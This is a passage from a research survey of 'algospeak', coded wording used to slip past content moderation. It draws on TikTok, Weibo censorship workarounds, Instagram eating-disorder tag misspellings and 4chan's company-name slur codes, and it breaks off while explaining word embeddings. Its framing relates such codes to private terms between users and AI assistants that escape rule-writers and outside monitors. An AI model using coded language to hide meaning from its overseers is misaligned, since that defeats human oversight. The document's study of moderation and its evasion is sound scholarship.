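# Algospeak: coded vocabularies under content moderation, and what they imply for private terms between people and AI assistants

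## How moderation reads words, and how words acquire hidden meanings

Algospeak is wording that people alter or substitute so that other people will understand it but automated moderation, as the speaker imagines it, will not detect it. Examples include writing "seggs" for "sex" on TikTok, saying "unalive" for "kill" or "die", and using a corn emoji in place of the word "porn". Merriam-Webster's entry for *algospeak* defines it as "self-censored and coded language used on social media to bypass content moderation". That definition assumes there is something to bypass. Often nobody outside the company knows whether there is, so the definition should include what the speaker believes about the system.

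The word "algospeak" combines "algorithm" with "-speak", a suffix for jargons. Merriam-Webster dates its first appearance online to 2021, and The Quint's *Algospeak* points to a tweet from December of that year. Wilton (2025), in *algospeak*, found the word in a May 2016 tweet about "filter bubbles", the narrowing of what each person sees online, but the tweet's writer seems to have meant something else by it. The word became widely known on 8 April 2022, when Lorenz (2022) described the practice in the Washington Post article *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time*.

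Adam Aleksic, a linguist who posts videos as the Etymology Nerd, gave the word a wider sense in his 2025 book *Algospeak*. In a Reuters interview carried in Nation.Africa's *Algospeak*, he calls the avoidance of censorship the old definition and says he tried to expand it, "arguing that everything is algospeak". His reason is that recommendation systems now influence which words spread. He told Fogarty, in *How 'algospeak' is changing language, with Adam Aleksic*, that creators pick up a trending word because it helps their videos reach more people, which makes the word trend more. He has a point, but the old definition is more useful for questions about moderation, because a creator who says "rizz" to catch a trend isn't hiding anything, and a term that covers every effect of every feed doesn't help pick out the words that a moderator missed.

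Those questions now apply to AI assistants as well as social media. In a long conversation, a person and an assistant can settle on expressions that nobody else would understand, and the company that built the assistant, like a platform, writes its safety rules in general language. How far the history of algospeak applies to that case depends on how platforms process words and how words take on new meanings.

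### The path of a post through moderation

Moderation starts with a written policy, which forbids broad categories of meaning, such as harassment or medical misinformation, because nobody could list every sentence that would count. Software then applies the policy to posts. The simplest kind is a keyword filter, which blocks or flags any text containing a listed string, whatever the context. A classifier is a model trained on, or instructed with, a definition of a category, and it decides whether a text belongs to that category. Human reviewers handle some of the cases that the software flags, users report, or posters appeal. Companies combine these stages differently, and many posts never reach a person.

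Platforms rely on automated moderation because of the volume of posts. According to TikTok figures reported by IT-Online, the company removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and automated detection accounted for 178,014,154 of them, or about 97%. The removals were about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies roughly 37 billion uploads in three months. TikTok later reinstated 8,838,710 videos, nearly 5% of those removed. This is not an error rate, because it leaves out wrongful removals that nobody reviewed again and posts that broke the rules but stayed up. The totals also don't separate videos removed for their words from videos removed for their pictures.

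According to Lorenz, platforms trying to combat misinformation down-ranked videos that mentioned the pandemic by name, whether or not they made false claims. People with nothing false to say began to call it the "panini", while anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party".

A policy can lead to errors in both directions. If it doesn't cover disguised wording, a moderator may allow the dance party because its name breaks no rule. If it restricts a whole topic, it applies to the nurse as well as the hoaxer.

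A keyword filter does worse, because it misses "dance party" until somebody adds the phrase to the list, and then it also flags people who are going dancing. Lorenz quotes a community manager for creators on the streaming site Twitch, who said that people there had to say "saltines" when they meant actual crackers, because Twitch treats "cracker" as a slur. Wink's *Algospeak*, a set of notes on Aleksic's book, records that social media platforms hid posts from the Charles Dickens Museum in London because of the first four letters of the novelist's surname. Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name also contains an obscene word. Each case is a false positive, an innocent text that the system flags.

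A classifier can use the surrounding words, so in principle it can tell an insult from a harmless use of the same word, but it is only as good as the definition and examples it is given. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of algospeak in the journal *American Speech*, reports that moderation systems treat "lesbian" as a category of pornography, which turns a statement of identity into a violation. A classifier can also make the opposite error and miss a coded term (a word, spelling or emoji with a meaning for insiders that its ordinary use does not show) in a sentence that looks ordinary. Some sex workers on TikTok, for example, describe themselves as accountants, and the sentence "I'm an accountant" contains very little evidence of the coded meaning.

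Human reviewers know more about the world than automated systems do, but not necessarily about the group whose posts they are judging. A reviewer who doesn't know the code will also take "accountant" literally. Some users fear the opposite mistake. Hughes and colleagues describe people from racially marginalised groups who hesitate to write "racism" or "people of color" when recounting their own lives, because they fear moderators will take the words as hateful. This is evidence that users have the fear, but not of how often moderators make the mistake.

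The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines content moderation to include demotion, demonetisation and account suspension as well as removal. Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, while demonetisation leaves it up but stops it from earning its maker advertising income. In 2017, when advertisers pulled their money from YouTube over unsafe content, LGBTQ creators said that the company had demonetised their videos for containing the word "gay". Demotion matters most on TikTok, where, as Lorenz explains, people find videos mainly through a feed assembled by the company's software, so even a large following does not guarantee an audience. Users speak of a shadow ban when their view counts suddenly drop and the platform has told them nothing.

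Speakers have to guess which words might be penalised. Hughes and colleagues point out that TikTok, YouTube and Twitch creators have no public list to check their scripts against. Some creators compile their own. Lorenz found shared documents listing hundreds of supposedly risky words. Others avoid related words as well as the obvious ones, and carry the habit to sites such as Tumblr, which according to Hughes and colleagues does not monitor text. A creator whose views fall cannot easily tell whether the cause was a word, the hour of posting or a dull video, and a creator who avoids the word learns even less. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, suggests that the punishment may be only a perception that nobody is willing to test. Algospeak therefore shows that speakers expected a penalty, but not that there was one.

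### How a substitute becomes a convention

On 25 July 2020 a TikTok user posted "I'm An Accountant", a song in which he jokes that he claims this job to hide that he is an actor, because nobody asks accountants questions. Hughes and colleagues trace how the phrase spread. In September the singer Iggy Azalea used the song in a video that drew more than 23.7 million views in three weeks. People who sold adult content on the subscription site OnlyFans began using the phrase, partly to get past filters and partly to avoid awkward conversations in person. In April 2022 Lorenz reported that "accountant" was an established word for a sex worker on TikTok.

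Most successful coded terms follow roughly the same process. Someone starts using a term in a new way, and the first listeners infer its meaning from context. Here, the song explained the joke, and an account's other posts indicated the poster's profession. With repetition, people come to understand the term without the song. Outsiders then learn it too, sometimes from a newspaper. Psychologists have studied the early part of this process in the laboratory with pairs of people.

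Listeners can make the inference only from what they already share with the speaker. The psychologist Herbert Clark calls this common ground, which is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. Two colleagues who eat together every week can say "the usual place" to each other. A third colleague who has seen them there would also understand the phrase, but they couldn't rely on it with her until they knew that she knew where they ate.

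Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, build a small formal model on Clark's idea. They propose that as a speaker alters a message more heavily, a classifier becomes less likely to detect its meaning, and fewer people recover it. For the second of these they suggest an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

U(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(m − m₀)))

where m is the amount of alteration, U the share of the audience that still understands, k the steepness of the fall, and m₀ the point at which half the audience has lost the thread. The useful territory for algospeak lies below m₀, with enough alteration to get past the software and not so much that readers give up. More common ground moves m₀ to the right, so a creator's long-standing followers can cope with wording that would baffle a newcomer. This is plausible, but the readers in the paper's own tests were language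 models, so the curve for human audiences is still a conjecture.

Social media creators have a commercial motive to repeat words. In Harvard Gazette's *Our viral vocabulary* (2025), Aleksic describes creators who copy viral words to help their own videos go viral. He adds that lexicographers wait for sustained use by a large number of people. Many coinages never reach that point. Wink's notes describe a TikTok creator who, in September 2021, persuaded his followers to use a chair emoji in place of the laughing one. The chair went viral and then faded, whereas the skull emoji replaced the laughing one and stayed in use. Aleksic's explanation is that lasting innovations are unobtrusive and fill a gap in the language. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is much easier to apply after a coinage has failed.

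Outsiders learn coded terms faster than they used to, because a recommendation system may show a post to people its author never had in mind. Aleksic discusses this "context collapse" in Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak*. His example is "slay", which came from the Black, Latino and queer ballroom scene in 1980s New York and is now used by people who don't know its source. Wider use doesn't make a word of praise less useful, but it may do so for a word meant to conceal. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, people online began offering to take others "camping", and the offer became famous almost at once. Hughes and colleagues quote an academic as saying that "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is".

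What a word or emoji means to the people who use it can also change over time when nobody is hiding anything. This is called semantic drift. To older speakers, "preppy" suggests Ivy League clothes and Ralph Lauren. Aleksic told Reuters that middle-school girls now use it for bright pink clothing with smiley faces. He thinks that the label passed from expensive brands to cheaper retailers with younger customers, and that TikTok shops then sped up the change by attaching the trending word to their stock. The new meaning is not in doubt, but the algorithm's contribution is his judgement, since nobody can observe how fast the meaning would have changed without TikTok.

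The euphemism treadmill is a more specific process, in which a mild substitute takes on the unpleasant associations of what it names and speakers replace it too. For example, "decease", as Wink notes, comes from a Latin word for departure, which speakers used to avoid the blunter *mors*. It has long since become a plain, rather legal word for dying, and people who want to be gentle say "passed away".

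### Respelling, reassignment and replacement

Evidence about coded language tends to run together three changes that work quite differently.

Respelling gives an old meaning a new written form, producing lexical variants such as "seggs" for "sex" and "g@y" for "gay". Reassignment gives an existing word or sign a new meaning without changing its form, as happened with "accountant". *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) puts these in separate classes of its taxonomy of disguised expressions because readers work out their meanings differently. A reader can sound out "seggs" but has to have learned what "accountant" stands for. In replacement, speakers abandon one code and adopt another over time. In a Chinese example from Aleksic, users wrote "harmony" to mean censorship, alluding to the government's talk of a harmonious society. When censors blocked that, users turned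 to "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Chinese, and later to "aquatic product".

One expression can involve more than one of these. "Harmony" was a reassignment before it became the first link in a chain of replacements, and Firoozfar and colleagues let an expression belong to several of their 11 classes. The distinction still matters because moderators have different options in each case. Engineers can often reverse a respelling, for example by turning a dollar sign back into an "s", and blocking "seggs" produces few false positives because it has no innocent use. Blocking a reassigned word like "accountant" would also block people who use it literally. A program that undoes respellings perfectly may therefore be useless against reassigned words, and researchers can't infer from its score on one how well it handles the other.

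Replacing coded words makes discussion of a subject harder to measure. Suppose posts containing a banned code fall by 90% in a month. A researcher who tracks only that code cannot tell whether people stopped discussing the subject or switched to a new word that nobody is counting yet.

Firoozfar and colleagues relate the replacement of recognised codes to the euphemism treadmill. The two processes look similar but have different causes. A code fails when the wrong party recognises it, which can take an afternoon. Everyone may understand a euphemism for centuries before it wears out, because that happens only when its users begin to feel the unpleasantness again. "Unalive" may be subject to both processes, since some speakers use it to get past a filter and others, Aleksic believes, because they find it more comfortable than "suicide".

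### Keeping out a machine

Secret vocabularies are much older than social media. English thieves used cant centuries ago, and gay men in Britain used Polari when sex between men was still a crime. Hughes and colleagues compare algospeak with these "anti-languages", the linguist Michael Halliday's term for the everyday speech of groups with reason to fear the society around them. Writers under censorship developed Aesopian language, in which an innocent story carries a forbidden meaning for readers who know how to interpret it. The Spectator made the comparison to algospeak in *The Aesopian language of algospeak*, published within days of Lorenz's article. Algospeak's closest ancestor is leetspeak, in which early internet users replaced letters with numbers and symbols to get past word filters in chat rooms.

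Leetspeak is meant to keep out machines rather than people. Clark distinguishes the addressees of a remark from bystanders who hear it, and Fillies and colleagues argue that algospeak is unusual because its addressees are human and its bystander is a machine. They call it an inversion of classical cryptography, whose users want machines to process a message that human eavesdroppers cannot read. In their view, the speaker wants as many people as possible to understand, and is not trying to build a hidden community. Hughes and colleagues see more of a boundary between insiders and outsiders. Both descriptions fit some of the vocabulary. Almost everyone understands "seggs", but "accountant" also helps hide the speaker's meaning from an inquisitive neighbour.

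A code that only has to fool software can still work after it becomes widely known. Millions of people can learn "seggs" without making it less useful, as long as the software stays the same. Cant was more vulnerable, because a constable who learned a word could understand it from then on. But the people who run the software can also learn coded words from the news, and when they add one to a filter, the change can apply to every new post at once, whereas a constable had to teach his colleagues one at a time. Speakers of cant could also often see whether a constable had understood them, while people posting online have to judge from their view counts whether a filter has caught a word.

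Aleksic told Reuters that people will always stay a step ahead of AI, because language keeps changing and much of its context is available only to humans. He may well be right about newly coined words, but the argument is weaker for a word with a dictionary entry, since a language model trained on public text can learn from the same explanations that people do. Older filters missed hidden meanings because they lacked common ground with the speakers, and Fillies and colleagues explicitly allow that a language model can have some. An AI assistant in a long conversation has a good deal of common ground with the user. In that case the assistant is the addressee, and the bystanders are the people who wrote its rules and any system that checks the conversation from outside.

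## Banned words and respellings on Weibo and Instagram, 2008 to 2018

Chinese internet users were working around keyword filters more than ten years before English-language newspapers took up the word "algospeak". Chinese sites often told users outright that a post or search broke the rules, whereas TikTok users often have to guess whether a filter exists. The Chinese record is therefore useful for studying how people respond to a real ban and how much work it takes a censor to keep up with them.

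### Nicknames for a government and a date

Chinese users ironically called censorship "harmony", a word from President Hu Jintao's slogan, so platforms that censored it were blocking the government's own wording. Users had replaced "harmony" with "river crab" by March 2008, when Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet and activism, discussed the new term on his blog. Xiao Qiang, a scholar of Chinese internet culture, discusses both words in *The grass-mud horse, online censorship, and China's national identity* (University of California, Berkeley, 2012).

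At the start of 2009, the Chinese authorities began a campaign against vulgar material online. Users responded with the grass-mud horse, an imaginary relative of the alpaca whose name, with different tones, is an obscene remark about the listener's mother. OpenNet Initiative's *Chinese fight internet censors with "Grass Mud Horse" cuddly toy* (2009) describes the animal as a way of making fun of the campaign. By March, a children's song about it had drawn nearly 1.4 million viewers, according to a New York Times report quoted in Language Log's *Franco-Croatian Squid in pepper sauce* (2009). The Times reporter couldn't fully explain the pun because his newspaper wouldn't print the obscene meaning.

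Any censor who could read Chinese would have understood the song about the grass-mud horse, although a filter for the characters of the insult would have missed it. People sang it for the fun of a public joke. Xiao thinks this kind of wordplay also shows critics of the government that they are not alone. A coded term can therefore remain useful to its speakers after it stops concealing anything.

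Because the ordinary word for "government" was sensitive, people wrote "heavenly dynasty" instead, an old-fashioned name for imperial China. Xiao observes that the phrase avoids filters and hints that the government is hardly modern. He expects such names to matter most once they lose their sarcasm and become the normal way to talk about the state. According to the Berkeley article, the inventiveness of Chinese users "would clearly make any crackdown futile".

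Four months before that article appeared, researchers had watched a crackdown on a version of the same nickname on Weibo, a site for short public posts that then had more than 300 million users. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that checked about 3,500 Weibo accounts once a minute from July to September 2012. The researchers had picked people whose posts Weibo often deleted, so the results describe outspoken users rather than typical ones. Almost 30% of the deletions came within half an hour of posting, and about 90% within a day.

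The version of "heavenly dynasty" in Zhu and colleagues' data began with a character that resembles the usual one but seems to combine the two characters for "bastard". On 22 August, 14 posts containing it vanished within several minutes of each other, although some were weeks old. Zhu and colleagues infer that a censor had just discovered the phrase and ordered a search for it. Over the next three days they counted 13 more deleted posts with the nickname, which suggests people went on using it.

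Once Weibo's censors recognised a code, they could find everything people had already written in it, whereas a constable who learned a word of thieves' cant couldn't go back and overhear earlier conversations. The censors used the same method on uncoded words. Between 3:25 and 3:30 a.m. on 27 July, Weibo deleted 44 posts by different users that contained the phrase "37 people", apparently the death toll from that month's rainstorms in Beijing.

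The most famous Chinese coded term is "May 35th", meaning 4 June. It refers to the army's crackdown on protesters around Tiananmen Square on the night of 3 June 1989 and the following day. People in China call the crackdown "six-four", but censors watch for that name, so people began to write "May 35th" instead. The novelist Yu Hua explained the practice to foreign readers in a newspaper essay, *The Spirit of May 35th* (2011). By June 2013 Weibo was blocking searches for even the number 35, and in late May 2014 it blocked searches for the whole phrase, according to China Digital Times' *Word of the Week*.

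By then, Xiao's website had spent years testing which searches Weibo blocked. China Digital Times' *Five Years of Sensitive Words on June Fourth* (2016) counts 264 blocked terms connected with the crackdown since 2011, a third of them for the date alone. Volunteers found these by trial and error, so the real number was probably higher. The terms included ingenious codes, such as "square of eight" for 64, and ordinary words such as "today", "that year" and "candle". In June 2012 the Shanghai stock exchange fell by 64.89 points, and Weibo blocked searches for "stock exchange" and "index".

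Nearly everyone who searched for "today" was looking for something the censor had no reason to block. Weibo accepted those false positives only in search results and only for a while, lifting many of the blocks a few days after the anniversary. Other bans also lapsed. Zhu and colleagues mention a scrambled form of "Communist Party" that Weibo's search rejected in April 2011 and allowed in October. A list of banned words may therefore shrink as well as grow, and a researcher who tests a word only once can't tell which is happening.

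Index on Censorship's *The Tiananmen Square massacre must not be forgotten* (2026) reports that puns about the massacre still come out of China each year, but calls them marginal and no match for the censors. It also suggests that people under 30 who grew up in China probably don't know that "Tiananmen Square" refers to anything besides the landmark. That claim isn't based on a survey and may be too strong. But if it is even roughly right, cleverer nicknames won't help, because "May 35th" works only for readers who already know that something happened on 4 June. A government that keeps people from learning about the event doesn't need to decode the nickname.

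### The price of keeping up

Weibo received about 70,000 new posts a minute in 2012. Zhu and colleagues estimated how many people it would take to read them all. They assumed that an efficient worker could read 50 posts a minute, so Weibo would need 1,400 people at any one time, or 4,200 over three eight-hour shifts. They thought so large a staff would be expensive and make many mistakes, and concluded that Weibo must be relying heavily on automation, with a smaller number of people improving the filters. The figure of 50 is only a plausible guess, because nobody had timed a censor, but a later and better-known calculation depends on it.

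A nickname like "river crab" is easy to ban because everyone uses the same one. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) examined how much work censors would face if the substitutes kept changing. The researchers used a program to replace the sensitive words in 608 previously censored Weibo posts with homophones, varying the substitutes for each word. They then posted the original and altered versions from 12 new accounts and tracked each post for 48 hours.

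The counts in Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues show what became of the two sets:

| | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed open | 31 | 177 |
| Lost when the account closed | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Slightly more of the altered posts than originals became visible, a statistically significant difference. Among posts that Weibo later removed, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. After two days, about 41% of each set was gone, with no significant difference between them. The extra hours can matter when people are passing on news, since readers may copy or repost a message before it disappears.

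The threefold difference is less reliable than it sounds because both averages leave out posts that disappeared along with their accounts, including most of the lost originals. The comparison is therefore between 31 posts and 177, although the researchers had published more than 500 of each. The account closures can't fill the gap. Weibo blocked or froze six accounts, so the 257 posts lost with them reflect at most six decisions, and it is hard to say how much the wording influenced any of them.

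Oddly, 326 posts that Weibo had once censored were also still up two days after being reposted in their original wording. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues offer two explanations. Their new accounts had no followers, whereas the original posters had thousands, so the censors may not have cared. Many of the posts also concerned old news, and posts about recent events disappeared more often. Both explanations suggest that Weibo's censors considered who was posting and when, as well as the wording. Altered wording might therefore have helped an established account with a large audience less than it helped these new ones.

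To test whether people could understand the altered posts, the researchers hired 22 Chinese speakers through an online labour market and had three of them read each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty understanding the post. The claim that 99% of the posts were comprehensible comes from these self-reports. When asked for the original words, readers supplied all of them in only 30% of cases and at least half of them in 60%. The instructions had also told them that some words had been swapped for similar-sounding ones, which Weibo users are not told.

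The two results are compatible, because a reader can understand the general meaning of a post about a corrupt official without working out his name. But the name may be what the author most wanted to convey. Of the three posts that most of their readers could not understand, one was a reply shown without the conversation around it. The other two concerned events of 2013, nearly two years earlier, and every important word in them had changed. The hired readers lacked the context that the authors' followers had at the time, so followers would probably have done better.

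The argument about cost starts with a count of innocent posts. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues had a sample of 11,712,617 ordinary Weibo posts and 422 censored keywords. They searched the sample for the program's substitutes and found an average of 5,510 matching posts per keyword. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so the daily number of false positives for one keyword would be

5,510 ÷ 11,712,617 × 100,000,000 ≈ 47,000.

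A censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need 940 minutes to check these, which is more than 15 hours. If instead the censor simply added the substitutes to the filter for all 422 keywords, the filter would flag

422 × 47,000 ≈ 20 million

innocent posts a day, a fifth of everything that people wrote on Weibo.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts a post twice if the post matches substitutes for two keywords, which makes 20 million too high. But the researchers averaged over the possible substitutes for each keyword, so a censor who banned every substitute at once would catch more than 47,000 posts. The reading speed is a guess. If a censor could read only 25 posts a minute, the 15 hours would become more than 30.

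Even so, the figures help show what a censor would have to give up. Checking the matches for all 422 keywords by hand would take about 6,600 hours a day, or some 830 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a large staff, but it is a fifth of the number Zhu and colleagues imagined for reading every post, and a government that cared enough could pay for it. Banning the substitutes outright costs nothing in wages, but it makes the site much worse for people who have no interest in politics. Weibo blocked the word "today" for a few days in June, but it is harder to imagine a company blocking a fifth of its posts all year, since people would have little reason to keep using the site.

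Censors could also reduce their work in ways the calculation leaves out, by reading only the matches that were spreading or those from people with a record of trouble. Zhu and colleagues found that the more deletions a user had already had, the faster the next one tended to come. This is consistent with Weibo watching particular people, although the same people may also have favoured the same words. A program that judged a substitute by its context would reduce the work much further, and computer scientists were already building such decoders for popular nicknames.

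In the survey reported by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Weibo users still ranked homophones among the three most effective ways around censorship, and 79% said that Weibo had censored them. Most of the 526 respondents were students, and their answers were impressions rather than test results. A Chinese survey company halted the questionnaire because of its political content, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two of the researchers for sharing it.

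### Misspelled tags on Instagram

The best-studied Western case from the same years concerns eating disorders. In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that presented extreme thinness as an ideal, and other publications soon criticised Instagram and Pinterest too. By May all three companies had announced restrictions, according to *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018). Their policies prohibited content that would "glorify", "promote" or "encourage" eating disorders, but didn't clearly define those words. Instagram enforced its policy partly by blocking search results for some hashtags and showing a public service message before the results for others.

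A hashtag tells readers what a post is about and lets strangers with the same interest find one another. Blocking a tag stops people from finding one another through it, but can leave the post up. Users also have fewer ways to get around a blocked tag than a blocked word. The substitutes in the Weibo experiment could change constantly because each reader only had to understand the post in front of them. A misspelled tag is useful for searching only if many people choose the same misspelling, and then a moderator can find it too.

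Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied the outcome in about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They identified 17 tags that Instagram had restricted and looked for lexical variants of each. A program proposed tags with similar spellings, and people judged which kept the original meaning. This produced 672 variants, or about 40 for each restricted tag.

The variants became more complex with time. Later research on the same posts measured this by edit distance, the fewest letters one must add, delete or replace to turn one spelling into another. "Seggs", for example, has an edit distance of three from "sex", because it replaces the "x" with a "g" and adds two letters. Posts with variants at distances of three and four became much more common in the two years after the restrictions. Chancellor and colleagues also found that posts with variants drew 15 to 30% more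 engagement than posts with the original tags, and contained more toxic material and more about self-harm and vulnerability.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found, in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, that the community's spelling moved further from the dictionary because each new wave of members started further from it than the last. Individual members used fewer variants over time and drifted back towards standard spelling. The researchers called people newcomers for the first ten weeks after their first post in the data, and called them committed if their activity eventually lasted at least ten weeks. Committed newcomers were about 5% more likely to use a variant than newcomers who soon left.

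Stewart and colleagues note that this pattern is unusual. In an earlier study of beer forums, members picked up the words in fashion when they joined and kept using them as fashions changed. Here, people adopted the most extreme spellings and then dropped them. One explanation is that newcomers use a difficult spelling to show that they belong, and stop when they no longer need to prove it. If the spellings are partly a way to show membership, the old words wouldn't necessarily return as soon as a moderator relaxed the ban.

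Another possible explanation, which the researchers couldn't rule out, is that some of the "newcomers" were experienced members who came back under new names after Instagram closed their accounts, using spellings they thought were safer. Their strange early spellings would then reflect caution learned from a ban. Instagram didn't give researchers the information needed to tell these people from real beginners. The differences between the groups are too small to settle the matter, and both explanations could be true of different people.

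Users also responded in ways other than misspelling. Gerrard collected 2,612 posts from Instagram and Tumblr accounts that identified themselves with eating disorders, which she found without searching hashtags. Only 779 posts, about 30%, had hashtags. Members recognised one another through their profiles and through habits that took her a long time to learn to read. Some profiles also carried a disclaimer denying that the account promoted anything, which she interprets as a message to moderators. A human reviewer with a few seconds for each post would be unlikely to interpret all this correctly.

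Gerrard believes that people left tags off because they no longer trusted them. That is likely true of some people, but she has no count from before 2012, and plenty of people never use hashtags. Her figure shows how much a study of tags can miss. Chancellor and colleagues could follow a person from a restricted tag to a misspelled one, but someone who stopped using tags would have disappeared from their data.

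### Whether the ban made things worse

The evidence that Instagram's pro-anorexia ban changed how users spelled their tags is very different from the evidence that it increased harm. Wired's March 2016 headline, "Instagram's pro-anorexia ban made the problem worse", combined the two claims. The headline's claim has remained popular because hundreds of new tags appeared after the ban, and the posts under them were more disturbing and attracted more engagement.

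The claim about spelling is well supported because Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which didn't restrict these tags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets from the same period, 15.0% contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After the ban, the share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter.

The totals probably overstate evasion, because the most common variants one letter away from the original include an ordinary plural and an ordinary adjective, which people would have written anyway. The more distant spellings are better evidence. Only 23 of the tweets contained a variant more than one letter away, whereas about a tenth of the Instagram posts contained a variant exactly four letters away. The two sites had somewhat different users, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, and Instagram's restrictions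 very probably caused the respelling.

The claim about harm had no such comparison, because nobody measured whether the content of similar posts on Twitter also became more disturbing between 2012 and 2014. Without that, one can't tell how much of the change on Instagram came from the ban. Comparing the variants with the original tags doesn't help much either, because different people may have been using each.

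Suppose 100 people use a tag equally often. Twenty are deeply involved and get 40 likes a post, and the other 80 are casual users who get 30, so the average is 32. Then the platform blocks the tag. The casual users give up, and the other 20 move to a misspelling, where the average is 40. Engagement on the variant is 25% higher than it was on the original tag, well within the range that Chancellor and colleagues reported. The increase comes entirely from the casual users leaving, not from anyone becoming more popular or more extreme.

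The real sorting was milder than this, since committed members were only a few percent more likely than others to use variants. But a comparison of likes gives a more direct reason to suspect that the variants themselves had little effect. Stewart and colleagues compared each member's posts with the same member's other posts, which removes the effect of some people being more popular. Once they accounted for edit distance, using a variant made no significant difference to likes. Greater distance went with slightly more likes and had no clear relation to comments. Much of the 15 to 30% may therefore reflect who used the variants.

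The ban may still have done harm. Stewart and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderation seemed to make offenders' behaviour more extreme, and the same could have happened here. People who moved to an obscure tag may also have met fewer posts about recovery. These worries are reasonable, but confirming them would require following the same people from before the ban to after it, and none of these studies did that.

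The headline also leaves out any effect the ban had on people who never joined. Blocking a tag mostly affects people who search for it, and established members have little need to search because they follow one another. A teenager who had heard a word at school and typed it into Instagram would find nothing, or would first see a message about getting help. To get further, she would have had to know one of the misspellings. Gerrard thinks blanket bans on hashtags don't work, but suggests they may have been meant for people like her.

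If the ban kept many such people away, it could have reduced total harm even while the remaining posts got worse. People outside the company could count the misspellings but not the users who searched for a tag and gave up, so the published evidence was always likely to make the ban look like a failure. Instagram could have settled the question with its own search records.

The platforms' own recommendations undermined their blocks on searches. During her research, Gerrard posted nothing and followed no users, but she browsed and saved posts as an interested person might. All three platforms began to suggest similar posts, and Pinterest emailed her almost every day with suggestions that included related material. The recommendation software relied on what people viewed, saved and followed, so it could group posts that had no tags, which a list of banned tags could not catch.

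## Programs that search for code words, and how they age, 2016 to 2022

Reassigned words are harder to block than respellings because people also use them innocently. In 2016 some Twitter users began to write "skype" when they meant a Jewish person, but a filter that blocked "skype" would also have blocked tweets about the video-calling service. Only the surrounding words show which meaning the writer intends.

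*Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) points out that the hidden meanings of code words are not in the public lexicon, so neither a program nor a newly hired moderator can look them up. Computer scientists therefore tried to write programs that could find coded terms by how people used them.

### Company names as slurs

On 22 September 2016 a thread on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, called on users to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. Google had just announced software that used machine learning to detect abuse, and the campaigners called their response Operation Google. They wrote "google" for a Black person and "skype" for a Jew. According to Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*, they wanted to get around the software and trick it into blocking the companies'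 own names. A keyword filter was likely to serve one of these aims, since it would either let "google" through as a slur or block Google's own name.

Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, found that on the day of the call, "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate and "skype" at almost twice. The burst was over by 26 September, although both words stayed more common than before. The researchers counted every use of the words regardless of meaning, so some of the increase must have come from people discussing the campaign or the company. The slurs themselves did not become rarer, which makes sense because the board's users had little reason to avoid them.

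Hine and colleagues searched a 1% sample of public tweets for the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million tweets. They remark that this fits poorly with the amount of press coverage. But a hashtag count misses anyone who used the coded words without a hashtag.

In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected about a quarter of a million English tweets containing the known code words. They labelled 1,999 of them by hand and trained a classifier that added up a weight for each word in a tweet. Words such as "white", "war" and "destroy" pointed towards the coded meaning. The classifier was right 79% of the time, catching 83% of the hateful tweets but also flagging 25% of the harmless ones.

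That second figure makes the classifier unsuitable as an automatic moderator. About half of the labelled tweets were hateful, whereas most people who write "skype" are talking about video calls. Suppose one tweet in 100 containing the word is hateful. Out of 10,000 such tweets, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 2,460 of the other 9,900, so roughly 97% of its flags would be false positives. The surrounding words can also cause errors. One tweet in the collection warned a racist that everybody now knew what the codes meant. Magu and colleagues labelled it harmless, but it contained four of the codes and the word "racist".

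### Words as lists of numbers

A classifier of this kind needs people to supply the codes. To look for unknown ones, researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists.

A toy version needs only counting. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear near "password" and near "kitchen", and gets (9, 1) for "email", (8, 2) for "website" and (1, 9) for "saucepan". Each pair of numbers defines an arrow on a graph, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are:

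cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For "email" and "website" this comes to (9 × 8 + 1 × 2) / (√82 × √68), or about 0.99. For "email" and "saucepan" it is about 0.22. The program has no definition of "email", but it places the word nearer to "website" than to "saucepan".

Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, learns the numbers for each word by prediction instead of counting. It starts with random numbers for every word, uses them to predict which words will appear near one another in a large body of text, and adjusts them a little after each prediction. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Each word typically has 100 or more numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

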